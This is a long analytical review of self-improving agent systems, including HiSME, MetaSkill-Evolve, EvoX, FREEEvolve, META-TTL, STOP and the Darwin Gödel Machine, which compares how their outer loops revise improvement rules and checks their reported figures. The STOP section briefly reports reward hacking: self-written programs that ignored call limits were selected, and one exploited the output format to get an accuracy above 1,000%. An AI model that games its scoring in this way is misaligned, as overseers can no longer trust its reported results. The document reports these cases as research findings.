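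Memento succeeded in 75 of the 90 attempts, so a developer who had chosen it for Minecraft would have got nearly the whole gain without an outer loop. But Memento was among the weakest methods on BFCL, and SkillX, which beat Memento there, did much worse than it in Minecraft. Only HiSME did well on both. These results give some support to the claim that no single procedure suits every domain, although two benchmarks are a small sample. HiSME's own fixed procedure was also uneven. Li and colleagues say that it improves on SkillX, and it did score 1.3 points higher on BFCL, but it scored 3.3 points lower in Minecraft.

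The token totals for the agent without skills aren't comparable between the benchmarks. The MineDojo total includes 13.8 million tokens for attempting the training tasks, but the BFCL total includes none. An agent at work would have to attempt the training tasks anyway. If the 150 training tasks on BFCL took as many tokens as the test tasks did, an agent without skills would use about 10.1 million tokens on them. HiSME used 11.5 million, so learning would have added only about 1.4 million, or roughly 9,000 tokens per task.

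In Minecraft, where the outer loop saved tokens, the executor needed about 40 rounds of interaction per task with the full system and 63 with the fixed rules.

### Which components matter most?

Li and colleagues also removed HiSME's components one at a time and tested each version on BFCL. Their published rates match single runs on 48 to 50 tasks, so readers can work out how many tasks each version solved.

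| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full HiSME | 0.780 | 39 of 50 |
| Without the filter | 0.735 | 36 of 49 |
| With fixed rules | 0.694 | 34 of 49 |
| Without the refiner | 0.694 | 34 of 49 |
| Without the extractor | 0.680 | 34 of 50 |
| Without the refactorer | 0.540 | 27 of 50 |

The agent solved five fewer tasks without the outer loop, the same drop as without the refiner or the extractor. Without the refactorer it solved twelve fewer, which was slightly worse than the agent with no skills in the main experiment, which solved 29 of 50 on average. Skills that came only from single traces therefore seem to have brought no overall benefit, even with an outer loop to improve the extractor. A developer who has to choose would probably gain more from a good way of comparing traces than from an outer loop.

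Li and colleagues also saved the skill libraries at intervals during learning and tested each one. The full system's libraries did better than those built with the fixed rules for most of the run, and contained more helpful skills and fewer harmful ones. The language model again labelled the skills as helpful or harmful, but the test scores don't depend on those labels.

### Do the rules help a new run?

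Li and colleagues tested whether the learned rules have any value of their own, which a better library at the end of a run doesn't show. They took the rules from a finished run, froze them, and started a new run with an empty library and no outer loop. Success rose from 0.694 (34 tasks) with the original rules to 0.771 (37 tasks) with the learned ones, nearly as high as the full system's 0.780.

Other measures were mixed. The average score with partial credit fell from 0.814 to 0.802. The executor made 88.5% of the tool calls that the tasks required, up from 86.7%, but 74.4% of the calls it made were correct, down from 77.8%. The learned rules seem to have led to skills that encourage more calls, which complete some additional tasks but add errors elsewhere.

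The new run kept all other settings from the run with the original rules, presumably including the training tasks. If so, those tasks had already shaped the rules, and the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would work on different tasks. *Learning from Revision Consequences* describes a stricter test on ALFWorld. An agent with frozen rules and a fresh library learns from one half of the test tasks, and its success is measured on the other half.

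With Qwen3-32B, SkillEvolver, which improves only skills, had a success rate of 42.5%. MetaSkill-Evolve, which also revises its rules, reached 49.3%, and HMED reached 50.4%. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the rates were 73.1%, 76.1% and 76.7%, respectively. These results are better evidence that learned rules can help on new tasks of the same kind. When Kong and colleagues applied learned procedures to different kinds of tasks, the results were uneven.

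### Figures that do not match

The version of HiSME with fixed rules has a success rate of 0.760 in the main results but 0.694 in the tests that remove components. The difference is more than three times the spread between its runs in the main experiment, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. SkillX has a success rate of 0.747 in the main results but 0.660 in an appendix, although the appendix labels 0.660 as the figure from the main table.

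The most likely explanation is that the paper combines two sets of experiments. The main text describes 150 training tasks and 50 test tasks, but the appendix recommends 50 of each, and the run that produced the "urgent" rule has "50_50" and the date 23 May 2026 in its name. The main text also refers to version 4 of the benchmark and the appendix to version 3, though the version difference may matter less. EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, a documentation page for a testing tool, lists 200 tasks in the category that Li and colleagues used, exactly enough for 150 and 50, and *bfcl v4* still includes that category.

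If the tests of components and of frozen rules came from the smaller experiment, they apply to a system that learned from 50 tasks and revised its rules ten times, and they can't show where the main experiment's four-point gain came from. The comparison of frozen rules is also missing some results. It covers 49 tasks on one side and 48 on the other, and if the missing tasks count as failures, the improvement shrinks from 7.7 points to 6. The outer loop was ahead in every direct comparison of success rates, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

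Li and colleagues also report in the appendix that they chose the tasks in the smaller experiment partly because the tasks used similar tools in similar patterns. This similarity makes skills easier to reuse, and reuse is the condition they give for HiSME's extra cost to be worthwhile. An agent that gets more varied requests would probably gain less.

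## When should the outer loop act, and how much should it control?

HiSME reviews its rules every five tasks, even if they are working well. It can change the advice that three of its components follow, but people fixed the number of skills the extractor drafts, the thresholds for disabling a skill and the interval between reviews. Other systems differ in when the outer loop acts, what evidence it uses and how much of the improvement procedure it can change.

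MetaSkill-Evolve also runs on a schedule, but it can rewrite more of the procedure. EvoX changes its procedure only when progress stalls. In FREEEvolve, a language model decides what to test and when to stop, following instructions that an outer loop learned in earlier runs. Meta-TTL also learns its rules beforehand and then freezes them.

| System | When the rules change | Evidence for a change | What the rules control |
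|---|---|---|---|
| HiSME | Every five tasks | Later results of each component's skills | How to write, merge and repair skills |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | Every two rounds of edits | Average gain from the latest edits, with diagnoses | Diagnosis, use of past edits, number of attempts, proposals, editing |
| EvoX | When the best score stops rising | Rise in the best score under each strategy | Which earlier programs to build on, and how boldly |
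| FREEEvolve | In a separate run beforehand | Agents that complete improvement runs produce | Nearly the whole run, including tests and stopping |
| Meta-TTL | In training beforehand | Scores over repeated attempts at validation tasks | How to rewrite the agent's prompt between attempts |

### Reviews at fixed intervals

The interval between reviews is a compromise between noise and delay. For a booking agent, a 50-task test has a typical error of seven percentage points. Reviewing after only five trips raises that error to 22 points, and waiting for 500 trips lowers it to about 2. But over 500 trips, a rule that spoils one booking in 20 would spoil about 25 bookings before a review could remove it.

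*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the improvement procedure into five jobs, each with its own file of written instructions. In the booking example, the first file would explain how to diagnose the wrong date, and the second would explain which earlier edits to look up for ideas. The third file covers how many alternative edits to try, from one to three, and the fourth covers how to propose them. The fifth covers how to write an edit into the skill and check the result. Together, the five files make up the meta-skill, *m*.

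Each round starts from one version of the skill, the *parent*. The system runs the agent with that skill on a batch of training tasks and picks the task with the worst result. The five components then write one to three edited versions, the *children*, and the system scores each child on a set of validation tasks. A child can become a parent in a later round only if it scored higher than its own parent. The system keeps a record of the children that didn't, because a failed edit can still be useful to a later one.

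The average gain per child is the procedure's meta-productivity:

*P*(*m* | *s*) = average of (1/*K*) Σ [*U*(*s*ₖ′) − *U*(*s*)]

Here *U*(*s*) is the agent's utility with skill *s*, *K* is the number of children and *s*ₖ′ is the *k*th child. If the parent solves 60% of the validation tasks and its three children solve 58%, 63% and 65%, the gains are −2, 3 and 5 points, which average 2.

Each child's gain is measured against the same parent score. If the parent scored four points too high by luck, all three gains come out four points too low, and adding more children doesn't correct the error. Such luck is likely, because a new skill becomes a parent by beating its own parent in a noisy test. Measured meta-productivity will therefore tend to understate what the procedure achieves.

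The slow loop runs every *H* rounds, where *H* is normally 2. It averages the gains of the latest *H* descendants, so normally only two results, and adds their diagnoses and scores. It then formats all this like a failed task so that the same five components can work on it. They diagnose what went wrong with the procedure and rewrite their own instruction files. The diagnosis identifies the file most at fault, but the system rewrites all five because they have to fit together. For example, if the diagnosis file sorts errors into finer categories, the proposal file has to use those categories too.

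As in HiSME, the new rules take effect without being tested against the old ones. But each line of descent has its own meta-skill, so a bad rewrite mainly affects the versions that inherit it.

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the system on OfficeQA (questions about documents), SealQA (questions for models that can search) and the household tasks of ALFWorld. They used the same frozen model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, for all five jobs. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out tasks.

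| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.78 | 29.17 | 92.31 |
| Hand-written skill, never edited | 36.09 | 29.41 | 90.38 |
| Skill edited by a fixed procedure | 48.94 | 37.21 | 92.31 |
| Full MetaSkill-Evolve | 55.32 | 45.26 | 94.23 |

The last step in each column, a gain of 6.4 and 8.1 points on the two sets of questions, combines three changes. The full version revises the meta-skill, writes more than one child per round and can look up edits from other lines of descent, while the version with the fixed procedure does none of these. Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute the gains to the revision of the meta-skill, on the grounds that nothing else changed. In a further test, they kept the slow loop running and switched off only the look-up of other lines. Accuracy was then 41.44% on SealQA, four points above the fixed procedure, but 39.84% on OfficeQA, nine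 points below it.

They also varied *H*, with three rewrites in every run. OfficeQA accuracy fell from 48.94% with a rewrite every two rounds to 41.35% with one every four and 39.84% with one every eight. The other two benchmarks changed by less than two points. They attribute the drop to rules written after a long gap, which no longer suit the current skill and overwrite good edits. But longer intervals also make the run longer, 24 rounds instead of 6, which gives the system more chances to pick a skill that does well on the validation tasks by luck. The experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

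The shortest of these runs also gives reason to doubt the main result. It had six rounds and three rewrites, and scored 48.94% on OfficeQA, the same as the fixed procedure. The run in the table had five rounds and two rewrites, and scored 55.32%. Much of that gain may be chance, since it disappeared in a run with just one more round and one more rewrite.

The ALFWorld gain is even smaller. All the ALFWorld rates in these comparisons are multiples of 1/52, so the full system probably solved 49 of 52 episodes and the fixed procedure 48. On SealQA, the simplest counts that fit the two rates are 43 correct answers out of 95 and 16 out of 43, so the two versions may not have answered the same set of questions.

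A retest in *Learning from Revision Consequences* gives more support because it averages three runs and covers two models. It compared MetaSkill-Evolve with SkillEvolver, which edits skills but not its own rules, on three benchmarks. MetaSkill-Evolve scored higher in four of the six comparisons, by 0.3, 2.2, 4.4 and 11.1 points, and lower in the other two by about half a point. The largest gain came on biomedical analysis tasks, where the model graded its own work.

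An outer loop also needs failures to learn from, and an agent that already solves over 90% of its tasks produces few of them. When Wang, Yan and colleagues raised the share of ALFWorld tasks used for validation from 10% to 25%, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 4.3 points. They think the larger set helped because it contained more failures, though it would also have made each score less noisy.

### The best version may be a poor parent

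MetaSkill-Evolve doesn't simply build on the version with the highest utility. It scores each possible parent as

*U* + 0.5*P* + 0.25/(1 + *n*)

where *P* is the average gain of its children so far and *n* is the number of times the system has already chosen it. Suppose version A solves 70% of the validation tasks, but the system has chosen it three times and its children were two points worse on average. Version B solves only 62%, but the system has chosen it once and its children gained six points on average. A scores 0.70 − 0.01 + 0.0625 = 0.7525 and B scores 0.62 + 0.03 + 0.125 = 0.775, so B is the better parent. Without the term for meta-productivity, A would have won by 0.7625 to 0.745.

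In a short run, this term will seldom determine which version the system chooses. A version that has never been chosen gets the full 0.25 from the last term. A new child of B that solves 68% has no children yet, so its *P* is zero, but it still scores 0.93 and easily beats both.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) studies how to choose which agent to modify next when coding agents improve by editing their own code. Each agent both solves coding tasks and edits itself, and it can be good at one without being good at the other. For example, one edit might add ready-made fixes for common bugs, which raises the agent's score but makes it no better at editing itself. Another might teach the agent to test its own changes more carefully, which adds little to its score at first but makes every later edit more reliable. A system that always builds on the highest scorer would choose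 the first agent and might never produce the better agents that the second could lead to.

They therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the expected utility of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody knows this in advance, so their system estimates it by pooling the test results of all the clade's members so far:

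tests passed by the clade / tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 8 and 7. Together the three pass 27 of 60, so the clade's rate is 45%. Agent B passes 10 of 20 and its two children pass 13 each, so its clade passes 36 of 60, or 60%. B is the better parent on this measure, even though A passes more tests itself.

For each clade, the system draws a random value from the range of rates that the clade's results make plausible, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it is sometimes picked even when another clade has a higher observed rate.

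On two coding benchmarks, the pooled rate correlated at 0.78 and 0.63 with how productive an agent's descendants turned out to be. Two earlier systems favour agents with high scores of their own, and the measures they used to choose agents had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. The new system's best agent solved 56.7% of a set of software tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the earlier systems. One of the earlier systems broke down before using half of its budget.

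The two measures of productivity can rank procedures differently. Suppose one procedure produces three children with gains of −6, −6 and 15 points, and another produces three that each gain 2. MetaSkill-Evolve's measure favours the second procedure, because its average gain is 2 and the first's is 1. But a search that keeps only its best child gets 15 points from the first procedure and 2 from the second. The best descendant is the better guide when tests are harmless and the system can discard failures, while the average matters more for an agent that tries every change on real customers.

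The pooled rate has a different weakness, because it doesn't subtract the starting score. An agent that passes 70% of its tests and has children that also pass 70% gets a higher rate than one that passes 40% and has children that pass 60%. Favouring the first agent may be right near the end of a search, but the rate is a poor guide to which agent is better at improving.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues also use the amount of evidence gathered so far to decide when to create a new agent. The earlier systems create an agent and immediately test it on many tasks, even if it fails the first nine. The new system runs one test at a time and can return to an older agent at any point. It creates another agent only when *N*ᵅ is at least as large as the number of agents so far, where *N* is the total number of tests and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a search with ten agents would need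 100 tests before creating an eleventh.

Knowing the true clade-metaproductivity would be enough to reproduce the choices of the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The proof of this assumes that tests have no lasting effects and that only the final agent matters. Neither assumption holds for a company whose agent buys tickets while it learns.

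### Waiting for progress to stall

EvoX, Liu and colleagues' system for finding better programs, uses a short program as its search strategy. For each attempt, this strategy picks an earlier program to change and may add others as inspiration. It also chooses whether to prompt the language model for a small refinement, a large redesign, or a change of unspecified size.

EvoX records the best score at the start and end of a window of *W* attempts (*W* = 10 in a run of 100). GPT-5 writes a new strategy only if the rise Δ is below a threshold. EvoX keeps all the programs found so far when it switches, so a bad strategy wastes some attempts but doesn't undo earlier progress.

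Each strategy also gets a score,

*J* = Δ log(1 + *s*) / √*W*

where *s* is the best score at the start of the window. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a higher starting point, which are usually harder to make. A rise of 0.1 from a score of 0.7 counts about 31% more than the same rise from 0.5. The size of this allowance depends on the task's units, however. On a database task with scores in the thousands, starting from 4,300 instead of 2,700 adds only 6%.

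EvoX stores *J* with a description of the search at the time, such as how widely the scores varied and the time since the last improvement. GPT-5 receives these records when it writes the next strategy. In the signal-filtering run, EvoX first stalled at attempt 20 and switched to refining its single best program, which led to no improvement. At attempt 40 it began to combine programs with complementary strengths, such as one that smoothed the signal well but reacted slowly and one that reacted fast. This produced the largest jump of the run, 0.119.

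A stall is a sensible trigger because the outer loop then does not replace a strategy that is still working. But a mediocre strategy can survive for a long time if its progress stays just above the threshold. Near the best possible score, every strategy stalls, so EvoX may replace good ones for no reason. Stalls are also harder to recognise in an agent at work. EvoX keeps every program, so its best score can never fall. A booking agent's success rate, however, rises and falls by chance.

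The fairest test of EvoX is against the random strategy it starts with, because both begin in the same way and make 100 attempts. Liu and colleagues report averages over three runs for 14 mathematical and computing tasks, each with two models. EvoX scored better in 26 of the 28 cases. Some margins were tiny, but on signal filtering with Gemini 3 Pro, EvoX averaged 0.735 and the random strategy 0.553. The random strategy scored better on a cloud-transfer task with GPT-5 and a database-query task with Gemini.

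This is good evidence that changing strategy helps, although the 100 attempts don't include the calls that write new strategies. It is weaker evidence for EvoX's way of choosing the next strategy, since switching to almost anything else might also have ended some of the stalls. On 172 harder programming problems, EvoX reached a median score of 75.5, while the best of three systems with largely fixed strategies reached 56.2. One of its mathematical results, for signal filtering with GPT-5, is uncertain because the main results give EvoX an average of 0.711 and an appendix gives 0.658. The rival system GEPA scored 0.689.

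EvoX and MetaSkill-Evolve both judge a rule by the results after adopting it, which depend partly on where the search stood at the time. HMED, the system in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, removes that influence by running the old and new rules from the same saved state. The records of these comparisons were more useful than the decisions based on them. HMED's success rate on ALFWorld was 54.1%, but it fell to 49.3% when HMED used the comparisons only to accept or reject changes, without showing the records to the model proposing later ones. SkillEvolver, which never revises its rules, also had a success rate of 49.3%.

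### Letting a model run the whole process

FREEEvolve, by Kong and colleagues, has no fixed loop for improving an agent. They describe each improvement problem as an environment with five parts:

*E*[*x*₀] = (*g*, *D*, *x*₀, *R*, *C*)

For the travel company, the goal *g* would be more correct bookings, the data *D* a set of simulated trips, and *x*₀ the agent's current harness. The function *R* runs a version of the agent and returns its scores and traces. *C* limits what the improver may request. In each request, the improver chooses which tasks to run, how many times to repeat them, how many to run at once and when to stop a slow one.

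The improver, or *evolver*, is the programming agent Claude Code with a single file of hand-written instructions. The system calls it once, and it works until it decides to return an improved agent. It may edit the agent but not the goal, the scoring or the limits. The instructions tell it to keep all evidence, continue from the best-supported version and use the available time, but it decides what to test, when to repeat a test and when to try several versions side by side.

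In one run on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the evolver undid three edits that had together lowered the score, but kept a useful piece of code from them. It ran a test on 2% of the tasks to find out why answers were breaking off, and traced the fault to the agent's own prompt. Later it retested a promising version before relying on the result, and then tried four variations on an earlier version. A fixed loop would have needed a separate rule for each of these steps.

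The outer loop has the same form, but it improves the instruction file, and its data are whole environments. To test a new file, the outer evolver gives it to an inner evolver, which uses it to improve an agent from the start. The outer evolver judges the file by the resulting agents and by the records of how the inner evolver worked, since the file has no score of its own. The outer evolver follows a separate copy of the original instructions, so a bad edit can't damage the process that has to correct it.

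Kong and colleagues then froze each learned file and used it on fresh agents. They also asked a language model to improve the original file without showing it any results. The table gives average percentage scores on held-out tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Hand-written file | Rewritten without data | Learned file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench (banking customer service) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 47.1 |
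| ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | 55.4 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 59.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | 61.0 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 70.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.9 | 81.4 | 78.7 | 83.1 |

Letting the evolver make all the decisions gained only 0.6 points on average with the hand-written file. The learned file added another 6.9 points. Rewriting the hand-written file without data added 1.3 points, so general advice that a language model already knows could account for a little under a fifth of the learned file's gain. The rest is evidence that the outer loop learned something from the runs, since the rewrite without data did worse than the learned file on all four benchmarks.

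They also took decisions away from the evolver one at a time while it followed a learned file on τ³-bench. The score fell from 47.1% to 39.1% when it had to test every version on all the tasks, because the long tests left time for fewer decisions. It fell to 43.7% when the number of parallel tests was fixed at 24, and to 44.8% without time limits on slow tasks. All three scores are above the 33.3% the evolver scored with the hand-written file and complete freedom, so good instructions seem to have mattered more than any one of these freedoms.

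These figures are imprecise. τ³-bench has only 29 held-out tasks, so the gain from 33.3% to 47.1% is four tasks, and the difference between 47.1% and 44.8% is less than one task. Kong and colleagues ran each search once and tested the resulting agent three times. The three tests show how much one agent's score varies, but not how much the agent from a second search would have differed.

Agents improved during the outer loop's own run gained an average of 13.6 points over the starting agents. Fresh agents improved with the frozen file gained 7.4, so about half of the larger gain carried over in the instructions. The rest may come from the extra computing time in the outer run, or from luck in a single search.

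The evolver also has to be a capable model. The next table shows τ³-bench scores for agents produced by outer-loop runs with different models as the evolver.

| Model in charge | Score on tasks used for improvement | Score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 35.0 | 33.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 59.5 | 49.4 |
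| Opus 4.8 | 51.5 | 51.7 |

Haiku 4.5 raised the score by 17 points on the tasks it could see but gained nothing on the held-out tasks. It scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on the visible tasks and almost 20 points lower on the held-out ones. A company that gives a model this much control can't rely on scores from the model's own tests.

On τ³-bench, the agent from FREEEvolve's outer run scored 51.7%, against 36.8% for both EvoX and Hyperagents. The resources weren't equal, since the other two stopped after five rounds without improvement while FREEEvolve had a full day on five machines. The learned files also didn't suit every new environment. The file learned only on ARC-AGI-2 lowered the Terminal-Bench average from 81.4% to 74.3%, and the file learned only on customer service lowered it too. Kong and colleagues suggest that differences in hardware and in how the tasks run may limit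 transfer. For instance, a file that sets how many tests the evolver runs in parallel could easily suit one set of machines and overload another.

### Settling the rules before work begins

*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also learns the rules in advance, but for a much smaller job. Its agent attempts the same task six times in text adventure games, and three times on websites or in customer service. Between attempts, a second model, guided by a *meta-prompt*, reads the record so far and rewrites the agent's prompt. The outer loop revises the meta-prompt on training tasks and then freezes it.

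Each series of attempts gets a single score that gives later attempts more weight. With *r*ₖ as the result of attempt *k*, as a share of the maximum, the score is

Σ *k* *r*ₖ / Σ *k*

An agent with results of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets a weighted score of 0.67, while one with the same results in reverse order gets 0.33. The plain average is 0.5 for both. But the weighted score still measures performance more than learning, because an agent that succeeds every time scores 1 without improving.

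A new meta-prompt has to beat the old one on validation tasks. Some tasks are much easier to improve on than others and would dominate a simple average, so Lou, Chen and colleagues divide the difference between the two meta-prompts' scores on each task by how much scores on that task have varied so far. A rise of 20 points on a task where scores typically vary by 20 then counts the same as a rise of 2 where they vary by 2. The outer loop accepts the new meta-prompt if the average of these scaled differences is above zero, so it can accept a worse one by chance.

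The clearest comparison is between the learned meta-prompt and an unoptimised one, using the same two models. The learned meta-prompt raised the score from 0.286 to 0.414 on three games not used in training, and from 0.722 to 0.766 on unfamiliar websites. After training on customer service for airlines and shops, it raised the score on customer service for a telephone company from 0.433 to 0.583. The gain was larger on the three games used in training, from 0.215 to 0.396, but the meta-prompt had been optimised on those games.

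Some of the learned rules would make sense in almost any job. If the agent repeats a mistake after a warning, the second model should work out why the agent ignored the advice instead of repeating it. If the agent finds a trick that works, the second model should record the trick and the conditions under which it worked. A booking agent with that rule might have stored "month first" as a fact about one American site. Lou and colleagues also tried GEPA as the outer loop, with a smaller model as the adviser. GEPA's meta-prompts contained many facts about particular games, and it scored 0.198 on the new games, against 0.232 for their own method.

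Training took 12 to 15 rounds and cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark. It relied on tasks that reset for each attempt, so the travel company would have to build simulated bookings first. The frozen rules also won't change when the company opens its office in Tokyo. But once the simulation exists, repeating the training for each new market might cost less than running an outer loop all the time, and the company could test the new rules before using them on real bookings.

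## Does there have to be a fixed top level?

Li and colleagues argue that an improvement procedure is probably flawed because people wrote it before seeing any of its results. The same argument applies to the outer loop, which people also wrote. In HiSME, for example, nothing revises the schedule for reviewing the rules or the limit on their number. A third level could revise them, but people would have to write that level too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, object that adding a level "merely shifts the issue upward" and leads to an infinite regress.

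Some designers stop adding levels once further gains look small. Others apply an improver to its own code, so that the same program serves as every level. A third group puts the agent and its improver into a single program that can edit all of itself.

### When is another level worth adding?

One reason to stop adding levels is that each new level can recover only the residual left by the one below. Suppose again that the engineer's procedure brings an agent to 70 solved tasks in 100, and that the best procedure of its kind would bring it to 80. If an outer loop finds a procedure that reaches 74, a third level can add at most six tasks. If it adds two, a fourth can add at most four. As long as every level ends up producing procedures of the same kind, all of them together can add at most ten tasks.

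Each added level also has much less evidence to learn from. HiSME's outer loop made 30 revisions over 150 training tasks. If a third level made one revision for every five of those, it would make six, and a fourth level working at the same rate would make one. On the 30 Minecraft tasks, the third level would make only one revision.

Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, measured the effect of extra levels on a toy problem. Each member of a population is a short list of numbers, and the first number is its prediction of a moving target. In every generation, each number grows by the value of the next one in the list, plus random noise. The last number changes only through noise. The second number therefore sets how fast the prediction moves, and the third sets how fast that speed changes. The 1,024 best predictors out of 16,384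 survive to produce the next generation. The table gives the average prediction error.

| Target | No extra level | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* | not given | 0.00037 | 0.0094 | 0.050 |
| *t*² | 13,000,000 | 7.5 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| sin *t* | 0.066 | 0.0010 | 0.00094 | 0.012 |
| sin(*t* sin *t*) | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

A target that moves in a straight line has a constant speed, so levels above the speed only add noise. On the most irregular target, every level helped, though by a smaller factor each time. A booking agent will never produce this much evidence, but the general lesson is still useful. Adding another level can make things worse, and the right number of levels depends on how the task changes.

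Lu, Towers and Foerster also proved that evolution can favour good values high in the list only if more than one member survives each generation. A number high in the list takes several generations to affect the prediction. With a single survivor, all members soon descend from the same one, so selection between lineages is over before the slow advantage appears. The proof covers only a very simple setting, but it is a reason to keep many versions of an improver instead of just the latest.

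Adding levels is still common. Taller stacks of step-size optimisers are less sensitive to their top setting, but someone still has to choose it. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three levels. The bottom level changes a model's training data, harness or weights. The middle level chooses the order of those changes and rewrites the policies that propose them, and the top level revises how the middle one schedules its work. The test used to judge the results is outside all three levels. According to *Dalek*, a system called Metaⁿ does not fix the number of levels in advance. It applies one operation recursively until the results converge, but the operation itself never changes.

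### A network that changes all its own weights

A learning algorithm designed by people changes an ordinary neural network's weights from outside. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without that algorithm. Their network changes all of its own weights, including those that determine its next changes.

A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, too many for the network to output a separate change for each one. Instead, it generates two lists of 100 numbers and multiplies every entry in one by every entry in the other, which gives 10,000 products, one per weight.

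The network starts with random weights. It runs for a while and then changes its own weights, with no rule prescribing how. The resulting version joins a collection. Versions that earn more reward get more running time, and so more chances to change themselves.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared this with hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the better version. In the simplest test, one lever always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. The network learned to pull the lever that paid 1 after about 40 self-modifications, no better than hill climbing. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it improved faster than hill climbing. The two methods used the same selection and differed only in where the changes came from, so selection had probably favoured networks that were good at changing themselves. The experiments were small, and the best network kept the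 pole up for only about 100 steps.

Self-reference doesn't let a network compute anything new. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-modifying one. But somebody has to find those fixed weights, usually with a learning algorithm, and self-modification avoids that step.

A rule outside the network still determines which versions run. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether to call that rule a minimal meta-optimiser. People wrote it and the network can't edit it, so in practice it is a fixed top level, although much smaller than a complete learning algorithm.

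### An improver that rewrites its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) applied self-reference to programs that call a language model. An *improver*, *I*, is a program that takes a solution *s*, a function *u* that scores solutions, and a language model *L*. It returns a new solution, *I*(*u*, *s*, *L*), which should score higher. Zelikman and colleagues started with a simple improver that prompts the model for several improved versions of *s* and returns the one with the highest score.

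An improver is itself a piece of code, so it can work on its own text. For that it needs a way to score improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the *meta-utility*:

*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over a set of tasks

If an improver brings one solution to 60% and another to 80%, its meta-utility is 70%. Every improver starts from the same solutions, so comparing final scores is enough, as it was for *J*₂. Each round then applies the current improver to itself:

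*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

The improver also serves as the outer loop, so nobody has to write a separate one. MetaSkill-Evolve does something similar when its five components rewrite their own instruction files. The weakness is that the meta-utility measures how well an improver handles ordinary tasks, not how well it rewrites improvers, which is what matters for the next round. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that an improver can be good at one without being good at the other.

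One test of STOP used a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that shows whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd, and a few labels are wrong. The solution is a program that predicts the labels of new strings. The average score on new puzzles rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5, even though the starting improver had scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%). Only three of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least three percentage points.

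One of GPT-3.5's mistakes shows why a weak model does badly here. It proposed strategies such as randomly replacing text in some lines of code. A short solution often still worked after this, but the improver's own code was longer and more likely to break. A broken improver does more harm in STOP than a bad edit does in a fixed outer loop, where it spoils only one product, because STOP uses the improver to write the next version of itself.

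Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds on five new kinds of problem. It beat the starting improver on all five. On 3-SAT logic puzzles, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on a problem about assigning facilities to locations it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Because the problems were new to the improver, this is good evidence that it had become better at improving, though they tested only one improver and picked a strong one.

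STOP can't change the language model or the scoring, and two of its results are reasons to keep the scoring fixed. When nothing enforced the limits on model calls, programs that ignored them scored higher and were selected. Another program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of over 1,000%.

### When better coding means better self-editing

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines the worker and the improver in a single coding agent. The system is named after the Gödel machine but relies on tests instead of proofs.

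The system begins with one simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then gives the new agent a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with high scores and few children are most likely to be picked, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

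On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools, for example, and had learned to make several attempts and choose the best. Two of the best SWE-bench agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

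All this assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible, because changing its own code is a coding task. The same would not hold for the travel company's agent, which could become excellent at booking flights without getting any better at editing Python.

Even for coding agents, the evidence is mixed. Coding skill seems to help with self-improvement, but it predicts it only loosely. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make every change, the gains soon levelled off, which suggests that the later agents were better editors. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) supports this with another of their results: 51.3% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, against 32.5% when the original agent did all the editing. But the rate was also 32.5% when agents edited themselves without an archive, so the comparison doesn't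 isolate the effect of better editors. In the tests of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, measures that favoured high-scoring agents poorly predicted how productive the agents' descendants would be.

The agents can't change the archive or how the system chooses parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that a fixed, hand-written prompt turns each failure log into an instruction for the next change. The prompt is written to find ways to improve "coding ability", so it would need rewriting for any other kind of work.

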